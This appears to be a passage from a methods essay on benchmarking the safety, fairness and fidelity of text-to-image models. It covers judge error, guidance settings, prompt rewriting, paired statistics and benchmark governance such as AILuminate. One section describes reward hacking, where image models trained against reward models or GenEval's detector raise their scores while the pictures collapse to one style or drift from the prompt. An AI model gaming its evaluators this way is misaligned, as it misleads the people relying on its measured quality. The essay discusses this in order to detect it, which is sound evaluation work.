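2. Ask three people to label each picture without seeing the model's name or the automatic verdict. Use separate questions for prompt fidelity, harm and picture quality, as the GenEval audit did for fidelity and quality. Keep the individual answers, because no judge can match everyone on pictures that divide people.
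3. Check each property separately, and break it down further. Good results on objects say little about counts or actions, and a judge that reliably detects nudity may miss a forged document.
4. Compare the judge's errors between demographic groups. Suppose a safety judge wrongly flags 8% of harmless pictures of women and 2% of those of men. If an alignment method raises the share of women among a model's surgeons from 20% to 50%, the measured unsafe rate rises from 3.2% to 5%, although every picture is harmless. For reward models and VQAScore, add matched pictures that differ only in the person's group, as far as possible.
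5. Publish the number of pictures in each of four cells: flagged by both people and the judge, passed by both, flagged only by people, and flagged only by the judge. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and agreement from these counts, which they can't do from a correlation. List the counts for every model, property and group, together with how often the annotators agreed with one another.
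6. Decide in advance when the automatic score is too unreliable to use. A reasonable rule is that if the judge's error differs between two models by as much as the claimed improvement, the comparison must rest on people's labels.

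## Running the models and comparing the scores

The scores also depend on how the tester ran the models. "Default settings" is too vague, because the usual settings differ between papers even for the same model. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) runs SDXL with a guidance value of 5.0, while *Guidance Matters* (2026) uses 5.5.

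### Settings to fix or report

- Model: the exact checkpoint and software version or, for an online service, the dates of the test.
- Prompt: the text that reaches the image model after any rewriting, and any negative prompt.
- Guidance value.
- Sampler and number of steps, and whether the model is an accelerated version.
- Resolution.
- Seeds, and whether every model starts from the same noise.
- Pictures per prompt, and whether all of them count or only the best.
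- Filters, and the number of attempts after a refusal.
- File format. When Zhang and Wan raised every pixel value by 1 out of 255, which nobody can see, scores on the question-based test DSG moved by 3.1 points per picture on average. Compression can change pixels by more than that, so testers should save pictures without loss.

A base model and its aligned version need identical settings. Unrelated models can each use their developers' recommended settings, as long as the paper reports them.

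### Guidance can look like progress

At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program combines the two predictions using the guidance value w:

prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

Raising w alone improves many scores. In an example from *Guidance Matters*, SDXL's image of an astronaut on a horse scores 31.45 on the reward model HPS v2 at w = 5.5 and 32.60 at w = 20, even though the strong guidance has begun to degrade the image. SDXL's GenEval score rises from 55.84 at w = 5.5 to 59.57 at about 14, but falls to 56.48 at about 16, so some of the rise is probably due to chance.

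The researchers then tested eight sampling methods presented as improvements on ordinary guidance. For each one, they calculated the value of w that would push the prediction equally far towards the prompt, and reran the unmodified model at that value. On 3,200 prompts scored with HPS v2, CFG++ beat SDXL 83% of the time when SDXL used its usual guidance value, but only 66% when it used the matched value. The win rate of the researchers' own method, which they designed to expose the problem, fell from 67% to 47%. Papers on alignment should therefore show the base model at several guidance values, in case a higher value would have achieved the same gain without training.

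Guidance can also change who appears in the pictures. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cite evidence that a correction for bias at one guidance value may not hold at another. They therefore judge a model by its largest distance from gender balance over a range of values. For portraits of a lawyer, they put that distance at 0.37 to 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.16 to 0.26 with StayFair, a method for keeping the balance steady. Both ranges exceed their tolerance of 0.10.

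These estimates come from a small model that predicts the outcome, which is about 19 times faster than generating the pictures would be. Its predictions were within sampling error in 18 of 24 checks, so it is better for finding settings worth testing than for replacing the test.

### Rewritten prompts

Many systems expand a prompt before generating an image from it. In the GenEval audit, Kamath and colleagues had people judge images from six models, with and without this expansion. The table shows the percentage of images judged correct.

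| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 85.9 | 10.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 92.8 | 15.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 95.3 | 22.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 95.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 94.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 96.7 | 3.6 |

Qwen-Image leads FLUX.1-dev by 19 points on the original prompts and trails it by half a point on the rewritten ones. Half a point is about three pictures, so rewriting the prompts effectively makes the two models equal. Rewriting them for an aligned model but not for its base model could therefore produce a large apparent gain even if the training had no effect.

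All six models received the same rewritten prompts from Bagel's public files. The two Stable Diffusion models and FLUX.1-dev use CLIP to read prompts, and CLIP cuts them off after 77 tokens (words or parts of words). Kamath and colleagues found that the lost endings mostly described style. In a fairness or safety test, the lost ending could instead contain a person's ethnicity or an instruction to leave something out.

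A shared benchmark should report its main results on the original prompts and a second set of results on one published list of rewritten prompts. A live rewriter may produce different text each time, so the base and aligned models would not get the same prompts. It may also soften a harmful request or add a demographic group, and the image model's score would then rise or fall because of the rewriter.

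### Faster models make different choices

Developers can retrain an image model to generate an image in one to four steps instead of about thirty. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 of these faster models fill in unspecified details the same way as the slower models they replace, such as the colour of the car when the prompt is "a photo of a car".

They combined 48 objects with four sentence templates to get 192 prompts, and each model generated 64 pictures per prompt. A vision-language model then assigned each object one of 11 colours or marked its colour as unclear. For every prompt, they calculated the total variation distance between the slow model's colour shares and each fast model's. They resampled the slow model's pictures to estimate the distance that chance alone would produce, then subtracted it. The correction is large. For LCM, one of the fast models,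 it reduces the distance from 0.204 to 0.054.

The table shows the corrected distances for six of the 14 pairs.

| Accelerated model | Replaces | Colour | Background | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NitroFusion, four steps | SDXL | 0.303 | 0.115 | 0.090 |
| Turbo | SDXL | 0.254 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| DMD2 | SDXL | 0.235 | 0.086 | 0.066 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | 0.203 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Lightning | SDXL | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
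| LCM | SDXL | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

A distance of 0.303 means that about 30 in 100 pictures would need a different colour for the two sets to match. The direction of the shift also varies. Turbo and DMD2 use less grey and more warm colours than SDXL, while FLUX.1-schnell uses more grey and fewer warm colours than FLUX.1-dev. When the prompt named a colour, the shift shrank by 74% to 90% in the five pairs tested.

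Ordinary scores barely reflect these changes, because each picture can be good on its own. Changes in CLIP score, PickScore, an aesthetic score and two measures of diversity each explained less than 5% of the variation in colour shift between objects. Human labels for 1,000 pictures ranked the six pairs in the table in nearly the same order as the automatic labels (a rank correlation of 0.94).

The distances do not isolate the effect of using fewer steps, since most accelerated models also run at a different guidance value and some at a different resolution. Guidance seems to matter for DMD2, whose colours shift in nearly the same direction as SDXL's when SDXL's guidance is raised. Resolution doesn't explain Turbo's result, because the shift was still 0.270 when both models generated images at 512 pixels.

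The team also ran a small test with 32 prompts about occupations. Turbo shifted the mix of perceived skin tones by 0.111 and raised a measure of gender bias by 0.070. LCM shifted skin tones by 0.038 without a clear change in gender bias, and Lightning showed no clear change in either. A difference in scores between a slow base model and a fast aligned one could therefore come from acceleration rather than alignment.

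### Seeds and the number of pictures

The evidence on how much random seeds affect results looks contradictory. *WISE* (2025), a test of world knowledge, reports narrow intervals and stable ranks over five seeds. *VisualPrompter* (2025) also found little difference between five seeds on more than a thousand prompts. But when Zhang and Wan ran four models on 1,000 COCO captions with three seeds, the ranking changed under CLIPScore and DSG, though not under VQAScore.

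Zhang and Wan conclude that a score is less trustworthy if its ranking of models is unstable, but the models may be too close to separate. The CLIPScore gap between PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.02, 0.13 and −0.01 on the three seeds, so the seed matters as much as the choice of model. Under VQAScore, the same two models are about ten points apart. A paper should report the variation between seeds and treat models as tied if the gap between them is no larger than that variation.

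For a fixed number of pictures, adding prompts usually helps more than drawing extra pictures for each one. With N prompts and k pictures per prompt, the variance of the average score is

(V₁ + V₂ / k) / N

where V₁ is the variance between prompts, because some are harder than others, and V₂ is the variance between pictures for the same prompt. If V₁ and V₂ are equal, 2,000 prompts with one picture each give a standard error 37% smaller than 500 prompts with four pictures each. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) shows what happens with too few prompts. Its authors repeatedly drew random subsets from 1,000 captions, and when the subsets were small, the models' ranges of scores overlapped heavily.

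Tests of a model's default behavior are an exception, because they need many pictures for each prompt. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, a true shift of 0.15 was detected 31% of the time with 8 pictures per prompt, 75% with 32 and 92% with 64.

Papers must also say whether they score only the best picture for each prompt. *AtelierEval* (2026), which tests how well people and language models write prompts, generates four pictures per prompt and scores the best one. This method is reasonable if users would also choose among four pictures, but its result can't be compared with a score that counts every picture.

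### Testing weights or a service

Evaluators can test a model's weights by running the model directly with the filters off. They can also test a service by sending prompts to a website or programming interface and recording whatever comes back, but this supports different claims from a test of the weights.

- "This training method makes the model safer" needs a test of the weights before and after training, with everything else unchanged.
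- "People who use this service rarely get unsafe pictures" needs a test of the service, with the dates, the access route and the account settings. The result may no longer hold after the provider's next update.
- "The model is unable to draw this" doesn't follow from a service's refusal, because a filter may be hiding what the weights can do.

In HEIM, Lee and colleagues counted both the pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter blacked out and the requests that DALL-E 2's interface rejected. The two rates aren't comparable, because each depends on how strict that model's filter is.

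A large improvement in a model's weights can make little difference to a service that also filters its pictures. Suppose a base model produces 120 unsafe pictures on 1,000 prompts and a filter blocks 90 of them, so 30 reach the user. Training then removes 60 unsafe pictures, but the filter would have blocked 55 of those anyway. The unsafe rate falls from 12% to 6% without the filter, but only from 3% to 2.5% with it. A provider can show both effects by testing the base and aligned models with the filter on and off.

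### Comparing prompt by prompt

Evaluations should report an alignment method's score as a change from its own base model's score, because the final score also depends on the base model. For example, a drop in the unsafe rate from 40% to 8% may be impressive, while a drop from 6% to 5% is little evidence that the method works, even though the final rate is lower.

The comparison is most precise when both models get the same prompts and the same starting noise. *Images Talk Back* (2026), a study of guidance methods, does this for every method it compares and generates six images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. It also keeps each method's settings the same across all applicable benchmarks, so no method benefits from being tuned for each benchmark separately.

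Suppose model A is the base model and model B is its aligned version. Each model generates one picture for each of 500 prompts. A produces 60 unsafe pictures and B produces 44. Both produce an unsafe picture for 32 of the prompts.

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 428 | 12 | 440 |
| A unsafe | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Total | 456 | 44 | 500 |

A test that treats the results as two separate samples uses only the totals. The overall unsafe rate is 10.4%, so

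z = (0.120 − 0.088) / √(0.104 × 0.896 × 2/500) ≈ 1.7

If the models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Most researchers would not call that significant.

The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the prompts on which the models differ. B fixed 28 failures and introduced 12 new ones:

z = (28 − 12) / √(28 + 12) ≈ 2.5

The corresponding probability is about 1%, or 1.7% in the exact version of the test, which is safer for small counts. The paired test is more sensitive here because the models tend to fail on the same prompts, which the separate-sample test does not account for. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.7 to 5.7 points, compared with −0.6 to 7.0 for separate samples. Someone should also look at the 12 new failures, which might share a subject that the model handles worse because of the training.

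When there are several pictures per prompt, testers should average the results for each prompt before calculating a confidence interval. Treating 2,000 pictures from 500 prompts as 2,000 independent results would make the interval too narrow. Yin and colleagues resample by object, keeping all the prompts about an object together, because these prompts also tend to give similar results.

A statistically significant difference can still be of little practical use. Zhang and Wan found that PixArt-Sigma's average VQAScore was significantly higher than SDXL's on one seed (87.16 against 86.01), but PixArt-Sigma had the better picture for 49% of prompts and SDXL for 50%. A paper should give the average change, its confidence interval, and the number of prompts that got better or worse.

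### Why one total is not enough

An average can hide losses on individual properties. For example, Lamba and colleagues note that image quality or diversity can drop after a model is trained to match prompts more closely. Scores of 90, 60 and 60 for safety, fidelity and fairness have the same average as three scores of 70. Any choice of weights is a judgment about which property matters most.

Adding a new model can also change how win rates rank the existing ones, even though their own scores stay the same. Suppose A is safer than B, but B follows prompts better. Each wins one of its two comparisons, so both have a win rate of 50%. Then C is added. It is less safe than A but safer than B, and it follows prompts worst of all. A now wins three of its four comparisons (75%), while B wins two (50%). If C had instead been the least safe, and had followed prompts better than A but worse than B,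 B would have had 75% and A 50%. At least half of the 26 models in HEIM are versions of Stable Diffusion, so a win rate there largely shows how a model compares with that family.

A better way to report results is as a profile of scores, with a minimum level for each. Before the test, the benchmark's designers decide how much loss is acceptable on each measure. A method passes only if the whole 95% interval for the change stays within the limit, because a small test can miss a real loss. Yin and colleagues used this approach to check whether a correction for colour shift harms quality. They allowed a loss of 0.010 in CLIP score, and the interval ran from −0.003 to 0.005.

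If a method has an adjustable strength, plotting its unsafe rate against prompt fidelity is more informative. This trade-off curve, similar to the one Bochernitsan and colleagues drew for fairness, lets testers compare two methods at the same unsafe rate, which is fairer than comparing one method's mild setting with another's strong one.

### A specimen results table

The table below shows how a paper could compare two aligned models, Larch and Rowan, each with its own base model. Both models and all the numbers in the table are invented. The tests run the model weights with filters off, using the original prompts and the same seeds and settings before and after alignment. Each test uses one picture per prompt, except the group balance test, which uses 100 per prompt.

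| Measure | Model | Base | Aligned | Change (95% interval) | Prompts better / worse | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, 500 prompts | Larch | 12.0% | 8.8% | −3.2 (−5.7 to −0.7) | 28 / 12 | Main goal |
| | Rowan | 20.0% | 6.0% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 78 / 8 | Main goal |
| Every atom correct, 800 prompts | Larch | 31.0% | 30.5% | −0.5 (−2.3 to +1.3) | 26 / 30 | Loss under 3: met |
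| | Rowan | 34.0% | 28.0% | −6.0 (−8.3 to −3.7) | 22 / 70 | Loss under 3: missed |
| Over-refusal, 1,000 harmless prompts | Larch | 2.0% | 2.4% | +0.4 (−0.4 to +1.2) | 6 / 10 | Rise under 2: met |
| | Rowan | 1.5% | 6.5% | +5.0 (+3.5 to +6.5) | 6 / 56 | Rise under 2: missed |
| Distance from equal gender split, 40 neutral prompts | Larch | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 (−0.03 to +0.01) | 22 / 18 | Rise under 0.03: met |
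| | Rowan | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) | 31 / 9 | Rise under 0.03: met |
| Stated group shown, 1,000 prompts | Larch | 96.0% | 95.5% | −0.5 (−1.5 to +0.5) | 10 / 15 | Loss under 2: met |
| | Rowan | 95.0% | 88.0% | −7.0 (−8.8 to −5.2) | 10 / 80 | Loss under 2: missed |

Rowan has the lowest unsafe rate and produces a more balanced mix of people from neutral prompts. But it misses three of the four limits because it follows prompts less well, fails on more harmless requests and more often ignores the group a user asked for. Larch improves safety much less but stays within every limit. Adding up the changes with equal weights, counting 0.01 of distance as one point, gives +2.8 for Larch and +2.0 for Rowan, so a single total would make these very different results look similar.

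The table can't show which alignment method is better because the base models differ. To find out, someone would have to apply both methods to the same base model, preferably at several strengths. A milder version of Rowan's method might meet all the limits and still remove more unsafe pictures than Larch's.

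## Keeping the benchmark valid and in shared use

Once a benchmark is public and popular, developers start to train for it. Some use its prompts or templates as training data, and others use its judge to decide which pictures to reward during training. This need not be cheating, since a developer who wants a model to count better may reasonably train it on a counting test. But the model's score is then not directly comparable with the scores of models that weren't trained for the test.

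### Flow-GRPO and GenEval

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, compared with the 84% they list for GPT-4o. They generated the training prompts with GenEval's scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt or differed from one only in the order of objects. They computed the reward by applying rules to the output of GenEval's detector.

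For each prompt, the program generates a group of pictures and rewards each one. For counting, the reward is

R = 1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested

It then compares each picture with the rest of its group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the prompt asks for four dogs and four pictures show 4, 3, 3 and 2, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which gives advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first picture more likely and the last one less likely. A penalty for moving away from the base model limits other changes.

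Tests that differ more and more from the training can help distinguish real improvement from overfitting to the test. The team ran several such tests, and all scores reported here are out of 100.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63 | 95 |
| GenEval tasks with 20 kinds of object absent from training | 64 | 90 |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13 | 48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, positions in the picture plane | 28.5 | 54.5 |
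| T2I-CompBench++, number | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| T2I-CompBench++, shape | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 73.4 | 72.4 |

The model clearly learned something general about placing and counting objects, which 12 of every 17 training prompts covered. It can apply this to new objects and, less reliably, to larger numbers. It got slightly worse at texture, which GenEval doesn't test.

Even so, 95% is suspiciously high. In the human audit of GenEval, the judge passed at most 81% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash Image pictures that people accepted, and at most 88% of those from Qwen-Image. At those rates, a model that made no mistakes would score below 90%. Training has therefore probably also taught the model to draw objects in ways the detector recognises, perhaps well apart and from a familiar angle. Such pictures can be good, but that part of the gain comes from easier detection. Human labels on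 pictures from before and after training would separate this effect from real improvement, but the paper's main text reports none.

A model can also score high on a benchmark while its images get worse. The model reaches 95% on GenEval with or without the penalty. Without it, however, the model's ImageReward score on the varied prompts of DrawBench falls from 0.87 to 0.44, and its score from DeQA, which rates picture quality, falls from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the two scores are 1.03 and 4.01.

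Later methods also compete on GenEval score. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 97% for TempFlow-GRPO after 3,800 training steps, against 95% for Flow-GRPO after 5,600. The two-point difference equals about 11 of GenEval's 553 prompts, far less than the judge's known error.

### Reporting the reward that the model was trained on

In preference training, researchers may optimise an image model against a reward model and then report that reward model's score as their result. Liu and colleagues did this with PickScore, which rose from 21.72 to 23.31 on test prompts. The rise shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people like the pictures better.

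In their own comparison, PickScore rose even further without the penalty, to 23.41, but the pictures converged on one style and different seeds gave nearly identical results. The other four scorers did not detect this collapse and still rated the pictures above the base model's. The team suspects that PickScore overlaps with those scorers. A second scorer is therefore little help if it favors the same pictures as the first, and someone also has to compare pictures across seeds.

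*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the pictures worse or see unwanted patterns in them. By that definition, automatic scores alone can't rule it out. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a model trained for 500 steps with HPSv3 as the reward model produced a superficially attractive picture that got a high reward but missed details of the prompt.

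*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two more cases. Some reward models encouraged unrequested, garbled text, and training pushed pictures towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. A judge can detect garbled text from a single picture. To detect the drift in style, the researchers compare the picture with one the frozen base model made for the same prompt. A benchmark could copy both checks, but it would need a different judge, because the researchers use theirs as part of the training reward.

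The simplest safeguard is for authors to disclose every prompt set, template and scorer they used to train the model or choose its final version, and to mark the affected scores in their tables. They can still report those scores, but should base their main claim on others.

### Remedies and their costs

Hidden prompts stop developers from training on the exact test. They would have made little difference to Flow-GRPO, because its training set already excluded the test prompts, and a hidden set from the same templates would probably have given a similar score. Hidden prompts work better alongside a public set drawn from the same pool. If each set has 1,000 prompts and a model scores near 60%, a public score more than about 4 points above the hidden score is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the model was trained on the public set. However, one organisation has to run every official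 test, and outsiders can't check the hidden prompts for mistakes. The prompts are also hard to keep secret, since a provider could record them when a tester sends them to its service.

A second judge should come from a different family of models. Li and colleagues added one because the critic that guided their training and GenEval 2's judge are both Qwen models. On prompts held out from training, their method gained 11.4 points with the Qwen judge and 8.8 with InternVL3.5-38B. It also gained 3.4 points on the original GenEval and 1.2 on OneIG-Bench, neither of which was used in training. The scales differ, but a gain on all four is much better evidence than a gain on one. The second judge needs its own human check, and it stops being independent when developers start training on it. An operator can keep it secret, but then no one else can repeat the scoring. A workable compromise is to use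 a public judge for everyday scoring and a secret one for official results, and to publish the secret judge when it is retired.

Using new prompts each cycle addresses the problem of models being trained on old ones. Baiju and colleagues also argue that automatic evaluators built on a static prompt set often miss subtle failures. But a new set may be harder or easier than the last, so the operator has to run some older models on both. If those models average 60% on the old set and 55% on the new one, a new model that scores 58% on the new set has done better than their average. This works only while the older models remain available, which is a reason to choose models with open weights for the comparison.

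Every score needs a version number that covers the prompts, the generation protocol and the judge. The operator should also decide in advance when to retire a test, for example, when people accept at least 95% of the pictures from each of three unrelated models. By that rule, GenEval was ready for retirement in 2025, when FLUX.1-dev, Bagel and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image all reached 95%, at least with rewritten prompts.

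Speed testing offers a precedent. In October 2023, MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, added Stable Diffusion 2 to its tests of training speed. Two years later, it acknowledged in *About MLPerf Training* (2025) that leading models had moved to a different design and the test no longer reflected them. For quality tests, publishing results for each prompt makes it easier to decide when to retire a version, because anyone can see which prompts still separate the models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)*, an entry in a university registry, provides these results for 17 models on 760 prompts, with human labels. Retiring a version means new results can't be compared directly with those in older papers, so authors should report both versions for one cycle.

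### AILuminate as a precedent

MLCommons already applies most of these remedies to text systems in its safety benchmark, AILuminate, which it built with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singapore government agency. The working group was open to anyone and chose the hazards by consensus (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Version 0.5 had problems that could have given users a false sense of safety. Its developers collected these problems and their fixes, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0 (*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, 2025).

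The benchmark has twelve hazard categories in three groups:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Contextual: sexual content and specialised advice, which testers can leave out where they pose no problem.

Version 1.0 has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, drawn at random from the same pool, with 1,000 per hazard in each set. MLCommons has published 1,200 of the practice prompts and shares the rest on request. It keeps the official set private and runs the official tests itself. It also holds prompts in reserve, and its contracts bar the suppliers from selling the same prompts to other customers. The judge, a group of language models, is secret too, because a developer who had it could use it to filter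 answers and get a perfect score.

Each system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. A system earns "Excellent" if it gives violating answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The other grades depend on its rate of violating answers divided by that of a reference, which is the weaker of the two best open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio up to 0.5 is "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor".

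Such grades are easy to read but need a version number because the reference can change. Suppose the reference gives violating answers to 2% of prompts. A system with a rate of 1.6% has a ratio of 0.8 and gets "Good". If a later reference has a rate of 0.5%, the same system has a ratio of 3.2 and gets "Poor" without having changed. The judge's errors add uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's error band can span several grades.

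MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* publishes separate results for bare models and for AI systems, which may include filters and other safeguards. Image benchmarks likewise need to separate weights from services. Under MLCommons' rules, developers may advertise a grade only for the system that was tested, with the same weights, system prompt and safety features. Results from old versions of the benchmark must carry a warning that they are obsolete, and scientific papers may use them only alongside results from the newest version. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

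### What would have to change for images

No released version of AILuminate tests image generation. MLCommons lists such testing only as in development, in its draft benchmark for disguised prompts. Its current multimodal research judges systems' text answers to prompts that combine text and pictures. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish and Shinde, 2026) presents a multicultural and multimodal benchmark that appears to come from this research.

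The closest thing so far is an internal pilot with 774 prompts for image models, 486 about sexual content and 288 about violence. Some are direct requests for harmful content, and others only imply it, such as a prompt for a very angry man pointing something at another man. Ghosh and colleagues expect that future tests may need more and harder prompts.

A full image version would need several other changes:

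- Some hazards would need new definitions. In text, specialised advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, which makes little sense for a picture. Defamation could be a realistic fake photograph.
- Testing for child sexual exploitation could create illegal images. Testers might have to check only whether a service blocks the request before generating anything.
- The judge would have to assess pictures. In an MLCommons pilot with picture inputs and text answers, none of the automatic judges accurately reproduced people's verdicts.
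- Over-refusal would need its own score, because AILuminate counts only violating answers. The rules forbid tuning a system to refuse the test's topics, but a score would show the problem directly.
- Fairness and controllability would need new tests. AILuminate 1.0 doesn't cover social bias, and a study of how to add it deals with gender stereotypes in text.

AILuminate is therefore more useful as a model for running a benchmark than as a source of test material.

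### Should there be a single standard?

One objection is that a shared benchmark imposes one group's view of harm and taste on everyone. AILuminate's prompts and guidelines follow US cultural norms, and its developers acknowledge that they held no public comment period. A majority of three raters decided each label for the answers used to train its judge.

MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) acknowledges that a "safe" or "unsafe" label hides how much people disagree. Averages across groups can also hide differences in quality. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti et al., 2026) finds that generated images of social activities are consistently more faithful for cultures of the Global North than for those of the Global South.

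The other main objection is that researchers will work on whatever the benchmark measures. The way they compete for the last few points on GenEval supports this. A shared judge would also spread its mistakes to every paper, while researchers using a variety of tests would have a chance to notice them.

But researchers concentrated on GenEval and PickScore even without an official standard. A popular test that nobody maintains has the same drawbacks as an official one, and no one to replace its judge or retire it. The objections are convincing against a single total score or a single verdict per image, but weaker against shared prompts and settings.

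The best answer is probably a small common core with optional modules. The core could contain:

- prompts about objects, numbers, positions and exclusions
- plain requests for harms that nearly all providers forbid, with harmless prompts that resemble them
- neutral prompts about people, with the observed shares published, and prompts that name a group

Modules could then cover regional harms, other languages, reference images and disguised prompts. MLCommons' work on culture already follows this pattern. Within a shared framework, regional partners decide what counts as appropriate, write the prompts and check them. By March 2026 they had produced more than 7,000 prompts for four locales.

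This leaves open who chooses the core, and a list of harms that "nearly all" providers forbid still reflects the providers' choices. Many authors would also skip the modules, though the operator could reduce this by making a different module compulsory each cycle.

### Who could run it, and why authors would use it

MLCommons is the obvious candidate to run the benchmark because it already has the rules, the software and a broad membership, but it has a conflict of interest. Its safety working group includes people from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all make image generators, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their systems in the first results. A university group would be more independent but might lack steady funding. The work could be split, with a consortium running the hidden tests and a university or public institute collecting human labels and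 checking the judge. Human labels are fairly cheap, so the larger expense is permanent staff to write prompts, run models and handle disputes.

Academic authors will use a shared benchmark if it saves them work. The operator could publish images and scores for common base models, so that authors would only have to run their own aligned versions of those models. Conferences could ask authors to report a result on the current version of the benchmark or explain why they left it out.

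Companies already use shared rankings when these help them advertise. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announces a new model by its rank on Arena, where visitors vote between pictures. It reports a gain of 79 Elo points over the previous model, which means voters should prefer the new model's picture about 61% of the time. Companies have less reason to publish an unsafe rate or a list of harmless prompts that their service refuses. They would probably publish these only if large customers or regulators asked for them.
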